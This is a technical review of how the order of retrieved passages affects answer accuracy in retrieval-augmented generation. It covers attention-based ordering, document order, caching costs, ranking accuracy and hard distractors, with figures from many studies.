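Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, base the passage order on the generator's attention instead of its accuracy. Their method, AttnRank, runs a small set of sample prompts through the generator once and records the average attention from the question's tokens to each slot. For later questions, it puts the passage with the highest relevance score in the slot with the most attention, the next passage in the slot with the next most, and so on. Around 400 sample prompts gave a stable attention profile, and for some models a single prompt showed the pattern.

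AttnRank uses attention from the first layer to measure which positions in the prompt the model favours regardless of content. Yi and colleagues found that early layers reflect position more than meaning. When they reordered passages using attention from different depths, the shallowest layers gave the highest accuracy. The attention-based scorers, by contrast, get their best signal of relevance from the middle layers.

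They also tested whether attention to a slot predicts how useful it is. For questions from HotpotQA, they combined two relevant passages with one irrelevant one and tried all six orders. All ten models scored 1 to 8 points higher when the relevant passages drew the most attention than when the irrelevant one did. Attention is a less direct guide than the accuracies from a rotation test, but AttnRank doesn't need questions with known answers.

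The profile depends on how the prompt separates the passages. When Yi and colleagues removed punctuation, capital letters and labels such as "Document [1]", the U-shaped attention pattern disappeared. Changing the prompt template is therefore another reason to measure the profile again.

### Testing the both-ends layout on real search results

Jin and colleagues compared the both-ends layout with the retriever's order on ordinary search results. They used the retrievers BM25 and e5, a stronger embedding model, and two generators from 2024, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Nemo 12B. The questions came from Natural Questions and PopQA, and the passages were Wikipedia extracts of up to 100 words. They ranked the passages by the retriever's scores, so reordering needed no extra model calls.

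The new layout made a negligible difference with few passages but clearly and consistently outperformed the retriever's order with many. Jin and colleagues say longer lists benefit more because the generator's bias against passages in the middle is stronger and because the list contains more distractors that could mislead it.

Both layouts put the top passage in slot 1, so the gain must have come from the order of the other passages. In a 40-passage prompt, the retriever's order puts rank 40 next to the question, while the both-ends layout puts rank 2 there and moves rank 40 to slot 21. In a five-passage prompt, the passage next to the question changes only from rank 5 to rank 2, and no passage is far from either end.

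However, the same paper found that accuracy with the stronger retriever rose at first and then levelled off or fell sharply as the number of passages grew, so a system that gains a lot from reordering 40 passages might do as well or better with only the best ten. The result also comes from fairly small models, and a generator whose accuracy depends less on passage position would gain less from reordering.

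### When the original sequence carries meaning

Ordering passages by relevance treats them as separate pieces of evidence. That suits a search over Wikipedia, where each passage may come from a different article. If the passages all come from one novel or contract, sorting them by relevance can put an event before its cause or a clause before the definition it relies on.

Yu, Xu and Akkiraju (2024) proposed order-preserving RAG in *In Defense of RAG in the Era of Long-Context Language Models*. The system chooses passages by relevance score, then arranges them in the order in which they appear in the document. With 128 passages, this raised the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 38.40 to 44.43. On multiple-choice questions with 192 passages, accuracy rose from 81.22% to 88.65%. With eight passages, the order made little difference.

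Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, found the same effect with GPT-4o. They used 229 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging 184,000 tokens, which they split into passages of up to 100 tokens. When the prompt had room for 30,000 tokens of passages, document order scored 93.1% and similarity order scored 87.8%. The difference is only about 12 questions, but document order also scored higher at every prompt size on NarrativeQA, which has more than 10,000 questions about books and film scripts.

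A prompt of 30,000 tokens holds about 300 such passages, or a sixth of the average text. Many of them probably come from the same scenes, so document order restores long stretches of the story that similarity order would break up. Eight passages from a whole book are unlikely to be adjacent, which would explain why their order made so little difference in Yu and colleagues' tests. Laitenberger and colleagues also attribute the gap to the continuity of the text, but they didn't test a random shuffle, which would show how much of the gap comes from similarity order being a poor layout for GPT-4o.

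For short texts, a system may not need to choose an order. On articles and stories of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, GPT-4o scored highest, at 91.2%, when given the complete text.

Document order doesn't determine how to arrange passages from different documents. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) notes that Yu and colleagues don't address this case, and Laitenberger and colleagues tested only single documents. A plausible compromise is to keep each document's passages together in their original order and rank the documents by their highest-ranked passage.

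Dated records can also be placed in chronological order. A patient's notes make more sense if a diagnosis comes before the treatment, and an updated policy should be recognisable as later than the one it replaces. There is little evidence that chronological order raises accuracy. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) tested it on health records by retrieving sentences with BM25 and sorting them by date. Accuracy was 1.2%, compared with 2.4% in BM25's order. Another method that also used chronological order but chose its sentences differently reached 25.3%, so the main problem was BM25's choice of sentences. With scores this close to zero, the test can't show whether chronological order helps once the right sentences are in the prompt.

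### Evidence that the model has to read in steps

Some questions require the model to combine passages. To answer "In which country was the discoverer of X-rays born?", it needs one passage that names Röntgen as the discoverer and another that gives his birthplace. The second passage may not mention X-rays, so a scorer that compares each passage with the question could easily rank it low, and any layout based on relevance would then put it where the model is more likely to overlook it.

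The distance between relevant passages can matter too. Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, tested questions that need two to four passages, with 20 passages in each prompt. GPT-3.5-Turbo and MPT-7B, a small open model, generally did better when the relevant passages were adjacent than when distractors separated them. This counts against the both-ends layout, which puts the two highest-ranked passages as far apart as possible, while the best-first and best-last layouts keep them together.

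A system then has to choose between putting relevant passages in good slots and putting them next to each other. Two relevant passages among 20 can occupy 190 different pairs of slots, and four can occupy 4,845 combinations, so Baker and colleagues tested only eight or nine arrangements for each type of question. The models they tested date from 2023 or earlier. A team whose users ask questions that need several passages should include adjacent and separated pairs in its own tests, since a rotation test with one relevant passage can't detect the effect of separation.

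The order of the relevant passages matters as well as their distance. Because of the causal mask, if the passage on Röntgen's birthplace comes first, the model processes it without access to the passage that identifies him as the person in question. *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models* (2024) calls this the misordered context problem and proposes repeating the whole set of passages. In the sequence A, B, A, B, the model reads A before B and also B before A. For k relevant passages, k copies of the set cover every possible order, but the passages then use k times as many tokens.

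### Reordering and prompt caching

Reordering the passages can also make answers slower and more expensive, because it can prevent the reuse of earlier computation. A generator stores intermediate results for each token as it processes a prompt. With prefix caching, vLLM and similar programs keep these results and reuse them when a later prompt begins with the same tokens.

The program can reuse stored results only up to the first difference between the two prompts, because each result depends on the text before it. If one prompt has the passages in the order A, B, C, D, E and the next has B, A, C, D, E, the program can reuse only the results for the instructions before the first passage. If the second order were A, B, D, C, E, it could also reuse the results for A and B.

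Ordering passages by relevance limits prefix caching because the order changes from question to question, and even five passages have 120 possible orders. *CacheClip* (2025) reports that prefix caching in RAG mostly helps with only the first retrieved passage. Ordering passages from least to most relevant would probably reduce reuse further, because the prompt then starts with the lowest-ranked passage, which is likely to change even between similar questions. Putting the question before the passages prevents prefix caching from reusing any passages between different questions.

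*CacheWeaver* (Tan, Gu and Li, 2026) measured what a system gains by ordering passages to suit the cache instead. CacheWeaver records the passage orders in recent prompts. For a new question, it starts with retrieved passages that follow one of those orders, then adds the rest in the retriever's order. The table shows the time to the first token of the answer with five passages of about 200 tokens each.

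| Order of the passages | Qwen2.5 1.5B, median | Qwen2.5 7B, median | Qwen2.5 7B, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 158.2 ms | 121.3 ms | 121.4 ms |
| Alphabetical | 108.0 ms | 81.2 ms | 76.3 ms |
| Retriever's order | 72.5 ms | 59.6 ms | 55.9 ms |
| Chosen for the cache | 57.9 ms | 40.1 ms | 51.4 ms |

Caching with the retriever's order roughly halved the median wait, so a layout that prevented all reuse would roughly double it. Choosing the order to suit the cache cut the median by another 20% with the smaller model and 33% with the larger one. However, the larger model's mean wait fell by only 8%, and the slowest responses didn't improve. A fixed alphabetical order was slower than the retriever's order, because one new passage near the start of the alphabet changes everything after it.

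Tan and colleagues created the texts and questions for this test so that consecutive questions shared many passages. The method saved no time on HotpotQA and TriviaQA, where this almost never happens. It therefore suits a customer-service system with many similar questions better than a general assistant.

Ordering passages to suit the cache means that the best passage can't also be assigned a chosen position. In Tan and colleagues' small tests of answer quality, accuracy was the same as with the retriever's order, but they warn that this doesn't show that order never matters. Reordering to save time is probably the better choice when the generator's rotation curve is nearly flat, but when the curve is steep, designers have to weigh accuracy against speed.

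Another approach is to store the results for each passage separately, so that the program can reuse them in any order. Answer quality then falls, which *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) attributes to the passages lacking information from one another. *SAFE-KV* (2026) finds that combining separately stored results reproduces the behaviour of the full computation with up to four passages but not reliably with sixteen. Recomputing everything from a chosen passage onward recovered 96% to 100% of the original behaviour in the paper's main sixteen-passage test. This could reduce the computation needed for frequent reordering, although longer prompts would still need some recomputation.

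## How the gain depends on the accuracy of the ranking

Reordering puts the top-ranked passage in the best position, so the gain depends on how often that passage is the relevant one. Hsieh and colleagues tested four scoring methods with Vicuna 7B, using Natural Questions prompts with the relevant passage in the middle of the list. The table shows how often each method ranked the relevant passage in the top three.

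| Scorer | 10 passages | 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 30% | 15% |
| Raw attention | 36% | 21% |
| Relevance prompting | 55% | 40% |
| Query likelihood | 69% | 58% |
| Calibrated attention | 74% | 68% |

All four methods did worse with the longer list, where the relevant passage competes with about twice as many others. Calibrated attention lost 6 points and relevance prompting lost 15. The test disadvantages raw attention, which is weakest in the middle of the prompt, but not relevance prompting or query likelihood, which ignore position. Even the 68% figure overstates how often the relevant passage would be placed in the best slot, because the test counts ranking it third as a success.

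### Answer accuracy before and after reordering

Hsieh and colleagues then reordered the prompts and scored the answers of two 7-billion-parameter generators, Vicuna and Tulu 2. The unsorted score in the table is the average of the scores with the relevant passage in slot 1, slot 10 and slot 20 of a 20-passage prompt.

| Dataset and generator | Unsorted | Relevance prompting | Query likelihood | Attention sorting |
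|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthWiki, Tulu | 78.8% | 95.6% | 95.5% | 94.2% |
| SynthWiki, Vicuna | 52.5% | 62.2% | 62.4% | 57.8% |
| Natural Questions, Vicuna | 56.6% | 58.7% | 59.9% | 62.9% |
| Natural Questions, Tulu | 46.3% | 44.6% | 43.9% | 44.6% |

With relevance prompting, Tulu gained almost 17 points on SynthWiki and lost 1.6 on Natural Questions. Both tests used the same number of passages, but SynthWiki's distractors are random biographies that a scorer can rule out by the name in the question, whereas many of the retrieved distractors in Natural Questions look relevant.

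Vicuna gained on both datasets, though much less on Natural Questions with relevance prompting or query likelihood. With ten passages, all three scoring methods raised the average for both generators on both datasets. The smallest of those gains was 0.2 points, for Tulu on Natural Questions with query likelihood.

### The hit rate needed to break even

A simple model gives a rough idea of how accurate the ranking has to be. Suppose reordering puts the relevant passage in slot 1 with probability r and otherwise leaves it in the middle. The expected accuracy is then

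r × a<sub>first</sub> + (1 − r) × a<sub>middle</sub>,

where a<sub>first</sub> and a<sub>middle</sub> are the generator's accuracies with the relevant passage in those places. Reordering beats the unsorted average a<sub>avg</sub> when

r > (a<sub>avg</sub> − a<sub>middle</sub>) / (a<sub>first</sub> − a<sub>middle</sub>).

For Vicuna on Natural Questions, this is (56.6 − 47.3) / (71.9 − 47.3) = 0.38. For Tulu, it is (46.3 − 35.3) / (56.9 − 35.3) = 0.51. Tulu needs a better ranking because it also scores fairly well (46.6%) when the relevant passage is at the end, which raises its unsorted average well above its score for the middle.

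The same equation can be solved for r using the accuracy after reordering.

| 20 passages, Natural Questions | Vicuna | Tulu |
|---|---|---|
| r needed to break even | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| r implied by query likelihood's result | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| r implied by relevance prompting's result | 0.46 | 0.43 |

Vicuna's implied hit rates are above its threshold, and Tulu's are below. Vicuna's implied rate of 0.51 also fits the recall figures. Query likelihood put the relevant passage in the top three for 58% of questions, so it must have put that passage first less often than that.

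The simple model leaves out several things, some of which could change the conclusion about Tulu. A relevant passage that misses first place may come second or third, or near the end, where both generators do better, rather than in the middle. Results for attention sorting show that such partial moves could matter. When the relevant passage started in slot 10, raw attention ranked it in the top three for only 21% of questions, yet attention sorting raised Vicuna's accuracy from 47.3% to 56.9%. With a hit rate of 0.21, the simple model would predict at most 52.5%.

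The unsorted average is also too high because two of its three slots are at the ends of the prompt, while most of the 20 slots are not. If accuracy changed linearly between the measured slots, the average over all 20 would be 54.4% for Vicuna and 43.8% for Tulu, and the break-even rates would fall to 0.29 and 0.39. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy in 2023 dropped much faster than linearly after slot 1, so the true averages for Vicuna and Tulu may be even lower. Reordering therefore probably gave Tulu about the same accuracy as a random order would have.

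It is also unclear where the top-ranked passage was placed. Hsieh and colleagues describe reordering as moving relevant passages toward the beginning "(or end)" of the input. On SynthWiki, the top passage probably went last, since Tulu scored 95.6% after reordering but only 80.4% with the relevant passage in slot 1. On Natural Questions, Vicuna scored 59.9% after reordering, far above its 50.7% with the relevant passage in the last slot, which suggests that the top passage went first. If the top passage went last for Tulu on Natural Questions, Tulu's break-even rate would be 0.97, and its loss would be due more to the placement than to the ranking.

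Finally, the model ignores the extra harm that a misleading distractor may do in the best slot.

The retriever's order already puts the relevant passage first for some share r<sub>0</sub> of the questions. In the simple model, the gain over that order is

(r − r<sub>0</sub>) × (a<sub>first</sub> − a<sub>middle</sub>).

To produce a gain, the scorer must rank a passage with the answer first more often than the retriever does. In Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues' comparison on Natural Questions, BM25 did this for about 24% of questions and the best trained reranker for 48%. For a generator with Vicuna's curve, where the two slots differ by 24.6 points, that improvement would add 0.24 × 24.6, or about 6 points. If the slots differed by only 3 points, it would add 0.7 points. On a collection such as Touché, where the rerankers ranked worse than BM25, the expected gain is negative.

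### One generator with five rankers

Jiang and colleagues compared several rankers with the same generator, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 20-passage prompts from Natural Questions. Each ranker first shortened the prompt to about half its length by removing the text it scored lowest. The researchers tested the shortened prompts in their original order, with the relevant passage starting in each of five positions, and then with the passages reordered by score. The last column gives the gain for prompts cut to about a quarter of their length.

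| Ranker | Relevant passage in slot 1 | Mean of five slots | Reordered | Gain, half length | Gain, quarter length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 53.7% | 49.5% | 50.3% | +0.8 | −2.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 72.5% | 67.0% | 68.7% | +1.7 | +2.7 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 73.0% | 67.2% | 69.9% | +2.7 | −0.6 |
| gzip | 64.6% | 60.9% | 64.4% | +3.5 | +1.3 |
| Query likelihood | 73.9% | 68.4% | 74.3% | +5.9 | +1.8 |

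Sentence-BERT, an early embedding model, and query likelihood make the clearest comparison because, at half length, each scored 5.5 points higher with the relevant passage in slot 1 than on average. Reordering recovered all 5.5 points with query likelihood but less than a third of them with Sentence-BERT. Jiang and colleagues also report that query likelihood had the highest recall of the rankers they compared.

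Prompts compressed with BM25 scored below the 56.1% that GPT-3.5-Turbo reached with no passages, so BM25 must often have removed the relevant passage. At a quarter of the original length, its reordered prompts scored 36.3%, lower than its unsorted prompts for any of the five starting positions of the relevant passage.

The row for OpenAI's embeddings isn't strictly comparable with the others. Its prompts used LangChain's both-ends layout, which may have put the top passage last, so part of the difference may come from where the passages were placed. gzip, a file-compression program, can serve as a crude measure of similarity because two texts that share wording compress well together. Its gain was larger than those of both embedding models, but its final score was lower because its starting score was lower.

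Gains were mostly smaller at quarter length, partly because a prompt with only a few passages has few middle positions. With query likelihood, the relevant passage's starting position changed accuracy by at most 2.6 points at quarter length, compared with 8.3 at half length. BM25's loss at quarter length didn't occur with every generator. LongChat 13B, an open model that Jiang and colleagues also tested, gained with every ranker at both lengths, by 0.6 to 5.9 points.

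### Answers that come late in a passage

Some ranking errors depend on where the answer appears in the passage. In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) grouped 92,749 questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, by where the answer begins. The table shows nDCG@10 for the groups with the earliest and latest answers. The researchers ran ColBERTv2 and the cross-encoder on a sample of 10,000 questions.

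| Model | Type | Answer in the first 100 characters | Answer after 500 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | 76.6 | 79.5 |
| text-embedding-3-large | Embedding | 85.2 | 71.1 |
| voyage-3-large | Embedding | 89.9 | 86.7 |
| ColBERTv2 | One embedding per token | 91.9 | 84.6 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | Cross-encoder | 93.5 | 94.5 |

Most of the embedding models tested gave too much weight to the opening of the passage. BM25 counts matching words wherever they appear, and a cross-encoder can match the question against any part of the passage. The published version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reports an average drop of 15.6% for embedding and ColBERT-style models.

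The effect is stronger in longer passages. *PosIR* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering ten languages, divided passages into 20 positions and measured how far the worst position's score fell below the best position's. Over ten embedding models, the gap averaged 18% for passages of up to 512 tokens and 41% for passages of about 1,500 to 2,000 tokens. The models varied a great deal, from inf-retriever-v1, which stayed at 18%, to NV-Embed-v2, which reached 81% and favoured the end of the passage. Splitting texts into shorter passages should therefore help, but it isn't a complete remedy, since the SQuAD passages averaged only 117 words.

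Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, traced much of this preference to training data. In MS MARCO, which many retrievers are trained on, the relevant text is usually near the start. They trained eight language models as retrievers on questions whose answers came only from the beginning of a passage, only from the middle, only from the end, or equally from all three. A small Qwen3 model trained on early answers scored 67.2 when the answer was in the first 100 characters and 40.7 when it came after the first 500. When trained on late answers, it scored 41.5 and 70.2, respectively. On SQuAD, balanced training reduced the same index by 57% to 87% compared with the worst one-sided version.

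When a retriever ranks a passage too low because the answer appears late in its text, a system that orders passages by the retriever's scores puts that passage where the model is less likely to use it. Reranking with a cross-encoder can correct the rank, but only if the retriever returned the passage.

A reranker that scores passages much as the retriever does may repeat the retriever's mistakes. Reranking had little measurable effect in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), where the reranker, like the retriever, used embedding similarity. The paper recommends a stronger reranker or one that uses a different kind of signal. It also notes that the small number of passages in the prompt may have limited the effect of their order.

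### Questions that need several passages

When a question needs several passages, the scorer has to rank all of them highly. If it has a 70% chance of doing so for each passage, independently, it succeeds on 49% of questions that need two passages and 24% of those that need four. In practice, the passages for later reasoning steps are often harder to rank than the first. If the question is where the discoverer of X-rays was born, a pointwise scorer, which scores each passage separately, can't identify the passage on Röntgen's birthplace as relevant without the one that names him as the discoverer.

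Baker and colleagues argue that reranking becomes impractical for such questions because the number of possible arrangements grows quickly. This is a serious problem for methods that combine rankings from many shuffled lists. A pointwise scorer avoids it by scoring each passage separately, but therefore lacks the context of the other passages. Listwise ranking, or searching in several steps and adding the first answer to the next query, would address that lack more directly.

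### When a better ranking doesn't improve the answers

A relevant passage may not be the one that helps the generator most. In *Inference Scaling for Bridging Retrieval and Augmented Generation*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 8B ten passages from Bing for each MS MARCO question and tried different orders. They rated the rankings by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the relevant passage's rank. They scored the answers by ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, and had GPT-4 grade them.

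| Order of the ten passages | MRR | ROUGE-L | GPT-4's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's order | .338 | 37.75 | 57.28 |
| Query likelihood | .435 | 36.78 | 55.34 |
| RankGPT with GPT-4o | .634 | 37.53 | 51.45 |
| Random | – | 35.92 | 51.56 |
| Relevant passage always second | .500 | 40.27 | – |
| Relevant passage always third | .333 | 39.69 | – |
| Relevant passage always fourth | .250 | 36.05 | – |

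Query likelihood ranked the relevant passage higher than Bing did, but the answers scored about a point lower. RankGPT nearly doubled the MRR, yet ROUGE-L barely changed and GPT-4's grade fell by almost 6 points. The order still affected the answers, since reversing RankGPT's list lowered ROUGE-L to 32.98.

The rank of the relevant passage doesn't fully determine the quality of the answer. When that passage was always third, the MRR was almost the same as for Bing's order, but ROUGE-L was 2 points higher, so the other nine passages must have influenced the answers too. Lee and colleagues conclude that a ranker built to maximise relevance doesn't necessarily produce the order that suits the generator. A passage may match the question closely and still explain the answer less fully than a lower-ranked one.

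The one-point loss with query likelihood is weak evidence of harm by itself. In the same paper, the HotpotQA accuracies for individual rankings are all whole multiples of 1/203, so that test probably used 203 questions. If the MS MARCO test was about as small, a one-point difference could easily be chance. The lack of improvement in the answers despite such a large improvement in MRR is harder to dismiss.

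Results on the other datasets were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions need two passages, RankGPT's order gave 52.2% exact answers, against 48.5% for random orders and 48.3% for query likelihood. A listwise ranker may handle linked passages better, but the sample is too small to be sure. On CRAG, a harder question-answering benchmark, RankGPT's order scored lower than the retriever's when graded by GPT-4 (50.5 against 52.4).

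### Choosing passages and ordering them

Reranking often helps by changing which passages enter the prompt, and this gain can be mistaken for a benefit of reordering them. *Rethinking the Necessity of Adaptive Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports results for Alpaca 7B, an older open model, on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions. With one passage in the prompt, where reranking decides which passage the model receives, it raised the score from 31.1 to 35.0. With ten passages, the score fell from 30.0 to 29.5. Mistral's instruction-tuned model gained 6.9 points with one passage and lost 0.4 with ten.

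*EncouRAGe* (2025) reports a similar limit. The researchers tested two rerankers on 2,000 questions sampled from each of four datasets, raising the ratio of candidate passages to passages kept. Retrieval scores kept improving as the ratio rose, but answer quality levelled off at a ratio of three in nearly every case.

Finding the relevant passage has a much more dependable effect. Yu, Han and Park changed only the retriever, keeping the generator, prompt and ordering method fixed, and compared answers to almost 12,000 SQuAD questions. Across groups of questions, the answers' F1 score rose almost linearly with the share of questions for which the retriever found the relevant passage (correlation 0.98 for one passage and 0.97 for five). When the retriever missed that passage, F1 fell to between 12 and 14, below the 17 to 19 that the generator reached on the same questions with no passages.

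*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of order by comparing reranked and embedding-based retrieval with the same amount of text in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently did better with reranking. GPT-4.1 and GLM-5.2 improved in most settings, but GPT-4.1 fell from 87.5% to 75% with 100,000 tokens and GLM-5.2 from 62.5% to 50% with 50,000. Each figure is based on eight questions, so each drop represents one fewer correct answer. The prompts may also have contained different passages, so some of the gains may come from selection rather than order.

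### How much a perfect ranking can still gain

Accurate ranking has become less valuable as generators have become less sensitive to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the 20-passage test on eight models. It used 500 questions per language and placed the relevant passage in slot 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20. The table shows the difference between the best and worst slots for five of the models, run without extended reasoning.

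| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

For GPT-5.2 in English, a perfect ranking that always put the relevant passage in the best position would gain less than 2.1 points over a random order. In the same kind of test in 2023, GPT-3.5-Turbo's best and worst measured positions were 22 points apart.

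Chance probably inflates even these small gaps. If moving the relevant passage from one slot to another changed the outcome for 10% of 500 questions purely at random, the best and worst of five slots would differ by about 2.3 points on average. The English results for the larger models are therefore compatible with no positional bias. The gaps of about 6 points in Arabic for DeepSeek-V4 and in Spanish for Qwen3 8B are harder to explain by chance, so a team working in another language shouldn't rely on English results.

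With a gap of 2.7 points, doubling the ranker's hit rate from 24% to 48% would add about 0.6 points under the simple model. Detecting a gain that small would take more than 20,000 test questions if the two orders gave different results on 10% of them.

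## Misleading passages near the top of real search results

A ranking error wastes the best position, and it does further harm if the passage placed there misleads the generator. Search engines rank many misleading passages highly because a text that nearly answers a question closely resembles one that does.

### Measuring how distracting a passage is

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how strongly an irrelevant passage tempts a model to answer. Their prompt contains the question and one passage, and tells the model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage lacks the answer. For question q and irrelevant passage p, the distracting effect is

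DE(q, p) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p).

An irrelevant passage's score is the probability that the model answers when it should abstain. Amiraz and colleagues calculate it from the probability of the first token of "NO-RESPONSE", so the model doesn't have to generate any text. They call a passage a hard distractor if its score is above 0.8 and a weak one if it is below 0.2. With Llama 3.1 8B, 72% of the irrelevant passages were either hard or weak distractors.

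One question in the study asks when the Japanese animated series One Piece first aired on Cartoon Network. The answer is April 2005. A search also returned a passage about a later English version, which the channel started showing on September 29, 2007. This passage covers the right series and channel but gives an exact date for the wrong event. It had a distracting effect of 1.0 for all seven models in the study. When Llama 3.2 3B received the relevant passage followed by this one, it answered "September 29, 2007". The model answered correctly when a weak distractor about Asian broadcasters replaced the misleading passage.

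A hard distractor for one of the seven models, which ranged from 3 to 70 billion parameters, was usually distracting for the others too. Absolute scores are less comparable across models. Falcon 3 3B, for example, often failed to abstain when instructed to, so almost any passage received a high distraction score.

Amiraz and colleagues put one distractor next to the relevant passage and averaged the accuracy over both orders. On Natural Questions, a weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, depending on the model. A hard distractor lowered it by 11.4 points for Falcon 3 3B, 8.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 5.9 for Llama 3.3 70B, so a larger model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

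### Better retrievers return more harmful distractors

Jin and colleagues tested whether the harm depends on the retriever. They combined one relevant passage with a growing number of irrelevant ones, either retrieved by the embedding model e5, Contriever or BM25, or drawn at random. Accuracy generally fell as the number of irrelevant passages grew, and those from e5, the strongest of the three retrievers, did the most harm. Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

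The likely reason is that an irrelevant passage has to resemble an answer more closely to get past a better retriever. BM25 may return a passage that shares a few words with the question, which a generator can easily dismiss, but a strong embedding model is more likely to filter it out. Reranking adds another filter, and Amiraz and colleagues found that it raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages in the top five ranks. With every retrieval method they tried, the effect was highest at the top of the list and fell further down.

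Cuconasu and colleagues measured how often hard distractors appear in ordinary search results. They searched Wikipedia for 500 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, using four pipelines: BM25 and the embedding model BGE, each with and without a reranker for the first 25 results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which passages were relevant. The last column of the table shows Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on a separate sample of the same size, with the top five passages in shuffled order.

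| Pipeline | Hard distractor in top five | Hard distractor in top ten | Qwen's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 37.1% | 50.5% | 51.0% |
| BM25 with reranker | 49.3% | 59.6% | 59.8% |
| BGE | 49.8% | 62.8% | 68.4% |
| BGE with reranker | 52.7% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The strongest pipeline put at least one hard distractor in the top ten for about two thirds of the questions. The share was 45% on TriviaQA and 76% on each of the other two datasets. The same pipeline also led to the most correct answers, 20 points more than BM25 alone, so choosing a weaker retriever to avoid distractors would do more harm than good.

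The paper's conclusion states that retrieved passages reduce accuracy on more than 60% of the test questions, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. A hard distractor can mislead the model when it is the only passage in the prompt, but the model usually still answers correctly when the relevant passage is also there.

### How position affects distractors

To test whether positional bias applies to distractors, Cuconasu and colleagues moved one hard distractor through five slots and filled the other four with weak distractors, so the correct response was always to abstain. Qwen 2.5 7B's probability of answering was 36% to 44% with the hard distractor at either end and 28% to 34% with it in a middle slot. The three Llama models generally showed the same U-shaped pattern, although their accuracy had depended less on the position of a relevant passage.

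They then put a relevant passage and a hard distractor in the same prompt, with three weak distractors. The table shows Qwen's accuracy.

| Slot of the relevant passage | Only weak distractors | Hard distractor in slot 3 | Hard distractor in slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8% | 75.1% | 72.9% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 73.8% | 71.5% |
| 3 | 79.2% | – | 71.6% |
| 4 | 79.9% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 76.7% | – |

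The hard distractor lowered scores by an average of 6.1 points in slot 3, where it was least distracting, and 7.4 points in slot 5, where it was most distracting. Moving it from slot 5 to slot 3 therefore recovers only about 1.3 points, and most of the loss comes from having it in the prompt at all.

A good slot increases the influence of whichever passage the ranker puts there. Suppose the top-ranked passage goes in slot 5 and its closest rival in slot 3, and one is relevant while the other is a hard distractor. Accuracy is 76.7% if the relevant passage ranks higher and 71.6% if the distractor does. Random ordering would average 74.2%, and a ranker that puts the distractor first more than half the time would do worse. A ranker that ranks the relevant passage higher 60% of the time gets 74.7%, a gain of only half a point over random ordering, while one that does so 80% of the time gains 1.5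 points.

Order matters more in this example than with only weak distractors. Moving the relevant passage from slot 3 to slot 5 adds 5.1 points here, compared with 3.5 when all the distractors are weak. But the ranker is also least reliable on these questions, since it has already placed a hard distractor near the top.

### Five ways to arrange real search results

For the main experiment, Cuconasu and colleagues drew another 500 questions from each dataset and gave the generators the top five or ten passages that the pipelines returned. They compared the retriever's order, its reverse, a random shuffle and two orders fitted to the generator.

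The order fitted to relevance follows the rotation test described earlier, so Qwen gets the top passage in slot 5. The order fitted to distraction assumes that the top-ranked passages are the most likely to mislead, so it puts the top passage where a hard distractor had the least effect, which is slot 3 for Qwen. The table shows accuracy with five passages from BGE and the reranker.

| Generator | Retriever's order | Reversed | Shuffled | Fitted to relevance | Fitted to distraction |
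|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5% | 71.3% | 71.0% | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8% | 68.0% | 66.7% | 67.3% | 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 69.6% | 69.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 74.4% | 74.6% | 74.3% | 75.5% |

No arrangement in the table differed significantly from shuffling. The same was true with ten passages and with the other pipelines, except when Qwen received ten passages from BGE without the reranker. In that case, the order fitted to relevance scored 71.0% and the shuffle 68.9%. About three of the study's 56 comparisons with shuffling would look significant by chance at the 5% level, so this single exception is weak evidence of a real difference.

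Cuconasu and colleagues explain the result by cancellation: relevant passages and hard distractors both tend to rank near the top, so an order that favours the top ranks helps both. Their controlled tests make this plausible, but the gain could be this small without cancellation. In the earlier example based on Qwen's rotation curve, the fitted order beat a shuffle by only 1.1 points, even though all the distractors were weak. The measured gain was 0.7 points. If two orders give different results on 10% of 1,500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 0.8 points, so the experiment can't distinguish 0.7 from 1.1, or either from zero. The experiment is good evidence that reordering gains little with these four generators, but weaker evidence that cancellation is the reason.

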